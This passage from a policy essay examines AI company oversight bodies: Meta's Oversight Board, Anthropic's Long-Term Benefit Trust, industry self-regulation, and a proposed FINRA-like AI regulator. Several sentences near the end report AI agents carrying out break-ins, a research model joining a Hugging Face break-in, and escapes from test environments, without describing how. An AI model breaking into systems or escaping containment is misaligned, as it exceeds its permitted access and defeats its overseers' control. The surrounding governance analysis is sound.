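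| Board may publish, with a penalty; rival launches | 70 | 60 | 25 | 85 | Waits |

If the board can publish its advice, the chance of public attention rises to 60%, above the 40% at which Larkfield decides to wait. An advisory board can therefore be powerful without any legal rights, as long as the company cares about its reputation and the public is paying attention.

A contract can have the same effect while the advice stays private. If Larkfield would owe $50 million and thinks it has a 50% chance of having to pay, the penalty adds $25 million to the expected cost, which is just enough to stop the launch. If the chance of enforcement drops below 40%, Larkfield launches anyway. Even a large penalty therefore deters little if nobody is likely to go to court.

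When a rival launches a similar product, pharmacies start signing long contracts with the rival, and a delay now costs Larkfield $70 million. Neither publication nor the penalty is enough alone, though the two together still are. Competition can therefore defeat a board even if nobody changes its rules. Fried and Reiter similarly argue that, across whole industries, companies without such guardians will rush to take the profitable opportunities that others give up.

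The cost of complying also depends on the company's employees and suppliers. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have limited shareholders' influence but left themselves open to "superstakeholders", such as employees and suppliers with large stakes in future profits. If staff threaten to leave rather than accept a board's decision, as they did at OpenAI in 2023, they raise the cost of complying, and a legal power that seemed sufficient may no longer be enough. The argument probably applies most strongly to decisions that threaten the value of employees' shares. Some staff care more about safety than their managers do, and their threats to leave would instead raise the cost of overriding the board.

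The condition describes the company's incentives, so Larkfield would follow bad advice as readily as good advice. Fried and Reiter mainly object that powerful guardians may do too much, since nobody can dismiss them for a mistake. Their evidence comes from two companies, Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, so it cannot show how often this happens. But the risk is a reason to give a board a clear remit and to let someone review its decisions, perhaps a court or a second body. The condition also leaves out harm to patients unless Larkfield expects to pay for it. A regulator that could fine the company for that harm would bring its interests closer to the public's.

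### Why a veto needs information, staff and secure tenure

A board can't veto a launch it doesn't know about. Suppose Larkfield's board may publish its advice and has the penalty clause, and no rival has launched. Overriding the board would cost Larkfield an expected $85 million, far more than the $40 million cost of a delay. But if Larkfield could launch without telling the board, and thought the board had only a one-in-three chance of finding out, the expected cost would fall to about $28 million. That is less than the cost of a delay, so Larkfield would bypass the board despite its strong powers.

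Schuett and colleagues note that a company can delay information or bury it in long documents, which can also weaken a board's veto. They advise boards to combine several sources, since managers' reports may be too positive and whistleblowers' reports too negative. They expect the most objective information to come from internal auditors and outside reviewers. Board members could also sit in on research team meetings, where they might hear about a problem before it reaches a formal report.

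Members who serve part-time need staff to read this material and carry out their decisions. Ben & Jerry's directors controlled none of the company's employees, who reported to a chief executive appointed by Unilever. When the company announced the end of Zinger's licence, the chief executive had a sentence added, against the directors' wishes, saying that Ben & Jerry's would stay in Israel. The directors had to send their own statement to NBC.

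A company can also use money to put pressure on its board. In 2022 the Ben & Jerry's directors alleged that Unilever had refused to pay them. In June 2025 Unilever stopped giving roughly $5 million a year to the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, some of whose trustees were also directors. Unilever said the trustees had resisted basic oversight and an audit. A company needs some control over how a board spends its money, but if it decides each year whether to pay, it can use that decision to retaliate. Schuett and colleagues prefer indirect funding, such as a trust that the company pays several years in advance.

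Tenure matters because a board's members usually decide whether to enforce its rights. In 2022 the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's outvoted Unilever's two representatives and sued Unilever, which owned the company. In 2025 Unilever moved its ice cream brands into a separate business, the Magnum Ice Cream Company, which amended Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years. The limit counted years already served, so the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two others had to leave. The remaining independent directors resigned because they would not sign the new owner's code of conduct. That left only the owner's two appointees, who are unlikely to vote for a lawsuit against it.

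Mittal and the other former directors asked a court in early 2026 to let them challenge the changes. A nine-year term limit is not unusual for a board, but the new owner chose it knowing which directors it would remove.

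## What do the boards that survived show?

Google's council, Axon's ethics board and DeepMind's health panel all closed. Their closures alone cannot show why boards fail, because boards that are still running may have the same weaknesses. Meta's Oversight Board has existed since 2020 and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust since 2023, and both hold powers that bind the company. Microsoft, DeepMind and IBM set up internal committees that also lasted for years, but all answered to the company's leaders.

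### How Meta's Oversight Board works

The Oversight Board reviews Meta's decisions to remove posts or leave them up. It has no say over the AI models Meta trains, so it isn't a frontier AI safety body like OpenAI's committee. It belongs in the comparison because few technology companies have let outsiders make final decisions.

In 2019 Meta committed $130 million to the trust that funds its Oversight Board and gave up the right to take the money back. This protects the board from a sudden cut in funding, but Meta decides whether to add more when the money runs low. The trustees can remove members for breaking the code of conduct, but not for how they ruled.

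Users can appeal to Meta's Oversight Board after Meta has rejected their complaint, and Meta can also refer cases. The board chooses a small number of these to review. Meta must follow the board's ruling to restore or remove a post unless doing so would break the law. The board can also recommend policy changes, which Meta must respond to publicly but doesn't have to adopt.

In 2023, Meta's Oversight Board ordered the company to remove a Facebook video in which Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, threatened his political opponents with violence, and Meta did. The board also recommended suspending his accounts for at least six months, but Meta refused. Removing one video did Meta almost no harm, whereas suspending a head of government might have led him to block Facebook in his country.

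### What the board has changed at Meta

In 2021, its first full year of rulings, the board overturned Meta's decision in 14 of 20 cases, which shows that its members were willing to rule against the company that funded them. The 70% rate doesn't measure how often Meta was wrong overall, because the board had picked difficult cases from more than a million appeals.

The Oversight Board had made more than 300 recommendations by 2026, and Meta had carried out 75% of them, according to Social Media Today's *Meta reaffirms funding for Oversight Board*. That is a strong record for advice that Meta could have ignored. But the 75% figure gives every recommendation equal weight, and some asked only for a clearer rule or a better explanation to users. Meta could reach a high percentage by accepting most of the easy requests, even if it refused the difficult ones.

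In January 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, ended the company's fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxed its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender identity. He said that earlier moderation had led to too much censorship. CNA's *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028* reported that many observers thought he wanted to please conservatives and the incoming Trump administration. There is no sign that Meta asked the board for an opinion first. Three months later the board criticised Meta for making the changes "hastily".

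Meta broke no rule, because it had promised to obey the board on individual posts and not on policy. The board therefore passes a strict version of the bypass test, although the January decision probably affected far more posts than all the board's rulings combined. Meta also writes most of the rules the board applies, so it can influence future rulings by changing a rule before a case arrives, although the members also consider human rights standards.

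### Meta's board in 2026

In the spring of 2026 Meta considered ending its funding for the board. On 28 May the board announced that Meta would instead add $13 million, enough to keep it running through 2028. In 2024 Meta had pledged at least $30 million a year for three years. If that pledge lasts until the end of 2027, the new money pays for one more year at less than half the earlier rate. Meta's 2024 revenue was about $164 billion, so it took in $30 million in less than two hours. Closing the board would have saved Meta very little, so its doubts probably had more to do with whether it still wanted outside review.

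The renewal did not make the board noticeably gentler. About a week later it said that an account ban raised "serious questions" about due process, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* (2026). In September Meta planned to test Community Notes, which lets users add context to posts, in 16 Latin American countries. The board saw benefits for free expression but warned of the risks of abandoning independent fact-checks, according to FinanzNachrichten's *Meta: Aufsichtsgremium warnt vor der Abschaffung unabhängiger Faktenchecks* (2026).

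On 20 October the co-chairs of the Oversight Board (2026) issued a statement about how Meta had handled elections, including Brazil's, and the Instagram account of "No Kings", a protest movement against President Trump. Combs (2026), in *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement*, reported that Meta blamed technical glitches, while critics suspected suppression. Such statements are not binding, so the board relies on publicity on the largest questions, as Axon's did. Unlike Axon's board, it has money set aside for two more years.

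### Who sits on Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's trust gets its power over directors from a single Class T share, which pays nothing and which the trustees cannot sell. The trust doesn't review products or posts. Anthropic said in 2023 that it did not expect the trustees to intervene in daily business, but wanted them to make sure the company's leaders had reasons to test future models for catastrophic risks, even when competitors were moving faster.

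Anthropic's board of directors chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. They were Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation; Kanika Bahl of the charity Evidence Action; Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative; the alignment researcher Paul Christiano; and Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures, a group of charities. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors after consulting the company.

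Only Shah, the chair, was still a trustee in July 2026. Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, joined in 2025, and the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined in January 2026. Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, became the fourth member that July. According to Quartz (2026), the trustees are paid only for their time and service. Christiano had moved to OpenAI's safety committee by September.

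The new trustees know a great deal about government, security and finance, but none of the four had made a career in AI research. They therefore depend more on Anthropic to explain its models than a group that included Christiano did. Their agreement with the company lets them request any information reasonably needed for the trust's purpose, but the company may withhold some material, for example to protect customers' secrets or to avoid a clearly unreasonable amount of work.

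### The directors the trust chose

Anthropic promised in 2023 that the trust would elect a majority of directors within four years, and the trust did so in about three. It first chose Jay Kreps, a co-founder of the software company Confluent, in 2024, and then Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. Chris Liddell, a former White House official, and Vas Narasimhan joined the board in 2026 and are the two members of its safety and risk committee. The trust seems to have chosen them too, which would bring its total to four directors.

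The trust's majority on Anthropic's board may be less secure than it looks. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the trust elects three directors and other shareholders elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, but the board's nominating committee, which Anthropic's founders are likely to control, must consent before that person can join or leave. These details need confirmation because HeadTopics rewrites other outlets' stories and puts the founders' share of the shareholder vote at 51%, while other reports put it at 50.1%.

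Part of the story is better supported. According to a Reuters report carried by The Standard, Anthropic is using an exemption from stock-exchange rules to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the nominating committee. If the founders can refuse the trust's candidate for the seventh seat, they could leave the seat empty and limit the trust to three of six directors.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reported that a majority of the seven co-founders will decide how to cast a single share worth 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose. Public investors will share the other 49.9%, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. This protects Anthropic from investors who want faster profits, and it also gives the people who run the company most of the power that the trust doesn't have.

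### How stockholders can change the trust

In a 2023 account published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, three lawyers who helped design the trust describe three ways to change its powers. The trustees and the stockholders can agree on a change. The trustees and the directors could also agree on one, but only until the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board. Finally, a large enough majority of stockholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent, and the required majority grows over time.

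Anthropic defended the last route as a safeguard for an untested design, and its lawyers said it also protects stockholders against the trustees' actions. Both reasons are sensible, but neither Anthropic nor its lawyers published the percentages in 2023, so outsiders couldn't judge how difficult such a vote would be.

The founders' new 50.1% share may have changed who can end the trust. If that share counts in a vote on the trust, no group of investors could reach a majority without the founders. The founders could protect the trust from impatient investors, or join with enough other holders to end it. Mowshowitz reads the filing in much the same way.

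The right to sue the trustees has a similar weakness. The company can sue to enforce the trust's terms, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. But neither has an obvious reason to sue if the trustees are too lenient with Anthropic. Members of the public might have one, but the arrangement gives them no right to sue.

Anthropic's corporate form, however, gives the trust's directors more freedom than ordinary directors have. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic may weigh its mission against shareholders' interests. In La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis illustrated the difference with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. He argued that Twitter's directors had a legal duty to accept Musk's very high offer even if they thought him the wrong owner. Anthropic's directors could consider more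 than the price in such a case.

It is harder to say whether they would use this freedom against their own chief executive. After OpenAI's directors removed Altman, Anthropic's investors and customers asked whether the same could happen there. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, told them it could not. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* argued that the directors could dismiss the chief executive and win in court, even if they expected shareholders to lose heavily, as long as they had properly considered those losses. The commenter still took Israel's assurance as evidence that the trust would not be a meaningful check. That inference is reasonable but weak, since a company's lawyer has a strong reason to calm investors during a competitor's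 crisis.

### The trust and the dropped pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. The first version, from September 2023, required stricter safeguards as models became more capable. Anthropic described it as a commitment not to train or release models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if it could not provide them. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with one that does not contain that promise.

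Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives several reasons. The company's tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, governments had acted slowly, and one company probably could not provide the strongest safeguards by itself. Anthropic also argues that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would take the lead.

Critics thought the company had gone back on its word. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) lists the promise not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous among the commitments Anthropic abandoned. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, replied in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, disliked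 the change at first but came to prefer it to a promise Anthropic was unlikely to keep. They still thought dropping the pledge made the company more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks.

Little is known about what the trust did. Earlier versions of the policy let the directors approve changes after consulting the trust, so the trustees could not veto them. Anthropic announced the new version without mentioning the trustees, and there is no public record of their advice. The trust's appointees did not become a majority of the board until 14 April, seven weeks later, so they could not have outvoted the other directors in February.

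The trustees may have agreed with Anthropic that a pause by one company would do little good, so the loss of the pledge does not prove that the trust failed its first serious test. After April the trust's directors could have tried to restore the pledge, and there is no sign that they did, but agreement would explain this as well as weakness would. A short public statement from the trustees would have helped outsiders tell which it was.

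The new policy gives the trust a new formal role. Anthropic must now publish a Risk Report every three to six months on the dangers of its models and its reasons for continuing. If a decision to go ahead rests partly on marginal risk, meaning the danger that Anthropic's model adds when competitors already offer similar ones, both the directors and the trust must approve the report. A company under competitive pressure might easily get such a decision wrong.

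Anthropic still has considerable control over when the approval rule applies. Its staff write the reports and decide whether their reasoning depends on marginal risk, and the company can revise the policy again. Williams and Freund would have preferred a rule requiring the directors to approve the release of any model above a certain level of capability. Such a rule would be harder to avoid because it would not depend on how the company justified the release.

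### Committees inside Microsoft, DeepMind and IBM

Microsoft formed its advisory Aether committee in 2017, and it was still working in 2023. In 2018 Eric Horvitz, then the head of Microsoft's research laboratories, said its advice had led the company to give up significant sales and write limits on use into other contracts. If so, Aether affected decisions that cost Microsoft money, which cannot be shown for most boards with greater powers. But Horvitz didn't name the customers or the products, so outsiders cannot check his account.

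In March 2023 Microsoft dismissed the last members of its ethics and society team, which had helped product designers apply the company's AI principles. Aether, a committee whose members serve on top of their ordinary jobs, continued. Closing it would have saved very little. A committee can also be less awkward for managers than a team, because its members have other work to return to after losing an argument.

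DeepMind's review committee met every two weeks in 2022 to consider research projects, papers and partnerships, according to the company. In the committee's best-known case, AlphaFold, the laboratory consulted more than 30 outside experts about the risks and benefits of release, including the risk that someone might use it to design something harmful. In July 2021 DeepMind published the code and, with a European research institute, opened a free database of predicted protein structures.

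Anyone can verify that DeepMind released AlphaFold, and the outside experts could confirm that it asked for their views, but nobody outside DeepMind can tell whether the committee changed the plan or approved what the company's leaders already wanted to do. DeepMind announced AlphaFold 3 in May 2024 without its code and limited the public tool to non-commercial use. By then Alphabet had a drug-discovery company, Isomorphic Labs, that used the technology. DeepMind released the code to academics six months later, after scientists complained. The committee's view of the AlphaFold 3 release is not public, so comparing the two releases shows only that DeepMind was more open when it had less to lose.

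IBM's AI Ethics Board is made up of employees from across the company. In a public letter in June 2020, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told the US Congress that IBM would no longer sell general-purpose face recognition software. This committed IBM to a change that customers could notice, but the letter doesn't show whether the ethics board proposed the withdrawal, approved it or heard about it later. IBM also seems to have earned little from the product.

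| Body | Scope | Power | Age | Decisions that outsiders can trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Oversight Board | Posts and content policy | Binding on single posts; advisory on policy | Since 2020 | Published rulings and Meta's replies |
| Anthropic's trust | Choice of directors; some Risk Reports | Elects a majority of directors; approves some reports | Since 2023 | Directors appointed; no known effect on a release |
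| Microsoft's Aether | AI products and sales | Advisory | Since 2017; running in 2023 | None; Horvitz said that Microsoft gave up sales |
| DeepMind's committee | Research, papers and partnerships | Internal review | Running in 2021 to 2023 | AlphaFold's release; committee's part rests on company statements |
| IBM's ethics board | IBM's use of AI | Internal review | Running by 2020 | Withdrawal of face recognition; board's part unclear |

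Older boards in this small group do not have more power. Aether, the oldest, can only advise, while Anthropic's trust, the youngest, has the strongest formal power. Meta's board has by far the best public record, mainly because it publishes its rulings and Meta has to respond to its recommendations. Aether may have had more effect on Microsoft's income than Meta's board has had on Meta's, but Aether's work is private.

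### Do binding boards last because their decisions are cheap?

Meta's record fits this explanation well. The company obeyed the board's ruling on Hun Sen's video but refused to suspend his accounts, and it did not consult the board before rewriting its rules in 2025. Restoring or removing one post matters much less to Meta than losing a country's users or angering an American president. Meta had also decided before the board heard its first case that only rulings on individual posts would be binding. The board may therefore have kept its power because Meta never let it make decisions that could seriously harm the company.

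But Meta had some reason to resist even the rulings that were easy to carry out. A public reversal is embarrassing, and ignoring a ruling would save the company the trouble of changing its decision. Meta kept its promise even while it was considering whether to close the board. The binding rule probably helped, since anyone could easily notice if Meta broke an explicit promise about a named post.

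The history of Ben & Jerry's suggests that a board may lose a binding power when its use becomes expensive for the owner. The company's independent directors kept their authority for about twenty years, but lost it after a dispute over sales in Israeli-controlled territory. This is one case from another industry, and the owners had other complaints about the directors, but the dispute began with a decision that cost the owner far more than earlier ones had.

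If Horvitz was right, Aether is a partial exception, because Microsoft's leaders took advice that cost them sales when they could have rejected it. They may have believed the sales were bad for the company anyway, since a scandal over face recognition could have cost more than the contracts were worth. An advisory committee can have this kind of influence as long as the leaders share its judgement.

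Anthropic's trust is the most important case because its power clearly covers decisions with a lot of money at stake. The company expects to be worth $1.5 trillion when it lists its shares, and it has warned investors that its public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon profitable work. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, thinks the real test will come when public benefit becomes costly. There is no public example yet of the trust removing a director, or of its appointees stopping something that Anthropic's leaders wanted to do. The trust has a strong power and has survived so far, but outsiders can't tell whether it would survive using that power.

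## Can rival AI companies police one another?

Under industry-wide self-regulation, competing companies agree on common rules and check whether the others follow them. This could remove one pressure that defeats a single company's safety board, because a company loses less by delaying a product if its rivals accept the same delay. But members have reasons to cheat and few reasons to punish each other. The best-studied scheme, in the chemical industry, did not make its members improve faster than other companies. American nuclear operators, whose scheme was backed by a regulator and an insurer, did better. AI companies have formed two associations since 2016, and neither is known to have punished a member.

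### Why each company gains by leaving the work to others

The public often judges an industry as a whole. In 1991 Jean Bélanger, president of the Canadian chemical producers' association, said that if a paint company made a mistake, "we will all be tarred by the same brush" (quoted in Webb's *Voluntary Codes*). A company can also benefit from its industry's good reputation without helping to earn it.

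Suppose Larkfield, the fictional AI company from earlier examples, and four rivals adopt a common testing standard. Compliance costs each lab $50 million a year. Each lab that complies raises public trust in AI, and that increase is worth $20 million to each of the five.

| Rivals that comply | Larkfield's gain if it complies ($m) | Larkfield's gain if it skips the tests ($m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 − 50 = −30 | 0 |
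| 2 | 60 − 50 = 10 | 40 |
| 4 | 100 − 50 = 50 | 80 |

Each of the five companies gains $50 million if all comply and nothing if none does. Yet Larkfield gains $30 million more by skipping the tests, whatever its rivals do. The same is true of its rivals, so the standard fails unless a company expects to lose more than $30 million by cheating. If the group catches and punishes one cheat in four, the penalty has to exceed $120 million.

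Expelling a member also hurts the association, which loses the member's fees and any influence over it, and the news damages the reputation that the scheme is meant to protect. Each member would rather let another make the accusation. A safety board inside one company also has a hard job, but it doesn't need competitors to vote against each other.

Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, discusses two further problems, adverse selection and moral hazard. Under adverse selection, the companies with the worst records are the most eager to join because membership improves their reputations the most. Under moral hazard, companies can relax their efforts after joining because outsiders see their membership but not their conduct. Jennifer Nash, who studied the codes of American trade associations, adds that a company can enjoy many of an association's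 benefits, such as its lobbying, without joining. She found that associations impose environmental codes mainly in industries the public considers unsafe or untrustworthy.

### Chemical plants inside and outside Responsible Care

The American chemical industry's association launched Responsible Care in 1989, after the Bhopal disaster in India and other accidents turned the public against chemical companies. Members promised to follow codes on subjects such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies. They reported their own progress, and in the programme's first decade the association expelled no one for breaking the codes.

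King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry self-regulation without sanctions*, compared members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, using data on about 3,600 plants owned by about 1,500 firms. They weighted the emissions that plants must report to the federal government by toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from its size and line of business. They made this adjustment because a large pesticide plant will pollute more than a small soap plant, however well its managers behave.

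Firms that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members, as adverse selection would predict. Members improved no faster than non-members, and some results suggested they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation "is difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions".

Companies chose whether to join, so the comparison can't prove that membership slowed their cleanup. Members' plants may have been harder to clean up for reasons missing from the data. But later economic work with different methods also found no benefit. In several versions of that analysis, members' plants raised their toxicity-weighted air pollution, relative to their output, by 7 to 9% compared with similar non-member plants. The average plant was cutting the same figure by about 6% a year.

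The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that the industry as a whole was becoming cleaner, which Lenox attributed mainly to public pressure and more efficient production. The industry replied that it had since replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification. In doing so it conceded part of the argument, since the programme that King and Lenox studied had no outside verification.

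The association's own figures are more favourable. 3E reports that members' rate of recordable employee injuries fell from 0.74 in 2022 to 0.64 in 2023, with no deaths. These figures measure workplace safety rather than pollution, and without the same figures for non-members, it is unclear how much the programme contributed.

The association behind Responsible Care also set up something like a safety board, the Public Advisory Panel. A former member who served for seven years concluded in *Environmental Ethics* that self-regulation can benefit the public and may achieve part of what government rules would, but leaves room for abuse. The association later abolished the panel, which he took as a sign of a tepid commitment.

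### When sanctions and outside audits help

Lenox and Nash tested whether sanctions matter in 2003 by comparing four trade association programmes. Polluting firms were generally more likely to join, except in a forest products programme whose association had expelled companies for failing to comply. The threat of expulsion probably deterred firms that wanted the reputation of membership without meeting its requirements. With only four programmes, though, some other difference between the industries could explain the result.

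Outside audits can help even when the penalties are weak. In a 2005 study of more than 3,000 American facilities, Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash found that those certified under ISO 14001, an environmental management standard that requires an outside audit, reduced their emissions more than the others did. The auditors did not have to publish their findings, and they had a conflict of interest because the facilities paid them. But a facility could lose its certificate, which some large customers required.

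Government oversight also affects whether companies regulate themselves. In 2010 Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied facilities that had told the US Environmental Protection Agency they would audit themselves. The facilities were more likely to keep this promise when regulators closely inspected them and their competitors, but less likely if they had made it under an explicit threat of punishment. Regular inspection therefore seems to strengthen self-regulation, while a promise made to escape a particular penalty may be only for show.

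### Why peer review worked for nuclear operators

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year, and every company operating a nuclear power station joined. INPO sends teams that include experienced staff from other utilities to inspect and grade each plant. It keeps the reports from the public but discusses the grades with the industry's chief executives at private meetings.

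*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, explains the institute's success. The title refers to the operators' shared belief that another serious accident anywhere could close every reactor in the country. In the chemical industry, a careless firm mostly damages its competitors' reputations along with its own, but a careless nuclear operator could have put its competitors out of business.

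The operators also had money at stake in each other's safety. Federal law makes every reactor owner help pay compensation if the damage from an accident at any plant exceeds that plant's insurance. A mutual insurer owned by the utilities took INPO's grades into account in its premiums, so a poor inspection cost money even if the public never heard about it.

The institute had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors and can shut them down. INPO had privately criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but its owner, Philadelphia Electric, changed little until the commission shut the plant in March 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its criticism to the company's directors, and the chief executive left in 1988.

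Rees makes a persuasive case about how the institute worked, but the amount of safety it added is harder to measure. Every operator joined, which left no American plants outside the scheme for comparison, and the commission tightened its own rules in the same years. Peer review can also miss serious damage. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, acid ate a large hole in the reactor's steel lid, and neither INPO nor the commission noticed before workers found it in 2002.

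AI companies share some of this exposure. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes a federal investigation into several leading AI companies during a wave of break-ins by AI agents. But AI companies compete much more directly than the utilities did. A nuclear operator in the 1980s usually sold electricity in its own territory, so it could help another company fix a reactor without losing customers. An AI company can win customers when a rival delays a model. There also appears to be no mutual insurer that charges AI companies more after a bad inspection.

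### The Partnership on AI

Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in 2016. It later grew to about a hundred members, including universities, news organisations and human rights groups. It runs working groups and publishes guidance on subjects such as synthetic media and the safe release of large models. Companies can ignore the guidance. The partnership does not inspect its members, and it cannot block a product.

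Access Now, a group that defends human rights online, resigned from the partnership in October 2020. It said that the partnership had not changed member companies' attitudes or made them consult civil society systematically, and that groups like it had a shrinking role there. Access Now was also campaigning for outright bans on some technology, such as face recognition used for mass surveillance. The partnership was unlikely to support such bans because its members included companies that sold the technology.

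The Partnership on AI could answer that it never promised to regulate anyone, and that companies will discuss difficult subjects more openly when nobody can punish them. This is a good defence of a forum for discussion, but it doesn't help anyone who wants a body that can stop a dangerous product. Like the members of Axon's board, Access Now had to choose between staying to get information and leaving publicly. As one of about a hundred organisations in the partnership, it had far less leverage when it left than the nine of Axon's twelve board members who resigned.

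Baidu, the partnership's only large Chinese member, also left in 2020, and reportedly blamed the cost of membership. Both departures were voluntary.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is closer to a trade association for the leading developers. Amazon and Meta joined its four founders in 2024. It publishes reports on testing and on companies' safety policies, and it helped create a fund of more than $10 million for outside safety research. In March 2025 it announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their models.

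Sharing information suits a voluntary body because a company that learns about a new attack can protect its own products at once. Members are therefore less tempted to cheat than when they have to run costly safety tests. They still have a reason to hold back anything embarrassing, and outsiders can't tell how much they share.

The forum has no known power to inspect members, stop a release or impose a fine. There is no public record of the forum or the Partnership on AI ever suspending or expelling a member. One reason may be that nobody has broken their rules, which require so little that a member would find it difficult to break them. Companies that belong to the forum reported serious escapes from test environments in 2026, with no visible effect on their membership.

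Companies do sometimes hold back when their rivals have not. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic pushed back its release schedule and delayed the initial training of its next model by six weeks, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article. These decisions show that the simple model of Larkfield and its rivals is too pessimistic about any particular company. But the competitive pressure remains, and both companies have asked for rules that would bind everyone.

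### A FINRA for AI

On 14 July 2026, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Demis Hassabis proposed that the United States create a stronger body to set standards, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private non-profit organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. It writes and enforces rules, licenses brokers, watches the markets for manipulation and settles disputes, and its members' fees fund it (Constellation Research, *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?*, 2026). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, oversees FINRA.

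Under Hassabis's plan, the body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as a frontier model. At first, developers would voluntarily submit these models for review up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for signs of deception and for dangerous abilities, such as hacking and biology. Industry would provide most of the money, but the board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before it could be deployed in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories if they judged one necessary.

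Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed the idea, while Sam Altman and Elon Musk praised it more cautiously. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reports that even David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, who usually opposes technology regulation, thought it better than direct government regulation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted something tougher. He proposed a government agency that could block a release from its first day, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares to the Federal Aviation Administration.

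Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who now runs a safety research organisation, accepted the practical case for starting with volunteers but asked for a precise plan to make the system mandatory. His objection matters because the voluntary stage has the same weakness as Responsible Care. A company that expects to fail a test can release its model without taking it, and the voluntary stage would end only when the tests were judged ready. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, warn that there is no settled science for such tests. A company opposed to mandatory testing could therefore argue for years, with some justification, that the tests were not ready.

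The plan also focuses on models that a company intends to release. A review 30 days before release would not have covered the OpenAI research model that took part in the Hugging Face break-in. Nguyen and colleagues want agreements that also guarantee access to internal models, and that tie this access to several years of funding so that a company can't quietly withdraw either one.

### Which of FINRA's powers come from statute

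A group of AI companies could copy FINRA's rulebook by signing a contract, but the contract would not have behind it the law that makes brokers obey. The Securities Exchange Act requires almost every broker that deals with the public to join a registered association, which in practice means FINRA. If FINRA expels a firm, the firm usually has to stop selling securities to the public.

| Power | What an AI body could do by contract | What the law adds for FINRA |
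|---|---|---|
| Write rules | Bind the companies that sign | The SEC approves most rules, and firms cannot opt out |
| Inspect | Ask members for records and models | A firm that refuses risks losing its business |
| Fine | Bill a member, which may prefer to leave | A firm that leaves to avoid paying cannot keep trading with the public |
| Expel | Take away a badge | Expulsion closes most of the firm's business |
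| Act against a rival | Risk an antitrust lawsuit | SEC oversight protects much of what FINRA does |

Even FINRA's fines depend on its power to exclude members. In 2011 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA could not sue to collect a fine from a former member. Brokers pay because they need their membership. In 2024 another appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage through a fast procedure before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The judges doubted that a private organisation could lawfully put a company out of business without prior government review.

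Kahn notes that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to a self-regulatory organisation and oversee it. Eastland and Cook report in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* that, under a plan the White House was reviewing in July 2026, a new AI regulator would have reported to the SEC. The SEC's existing authority may explain that choice. But that authority covers securities, and an AI model is not a security, so Congress would probably have to act before a developer could lose the right to release models for refusing to join the regulator.

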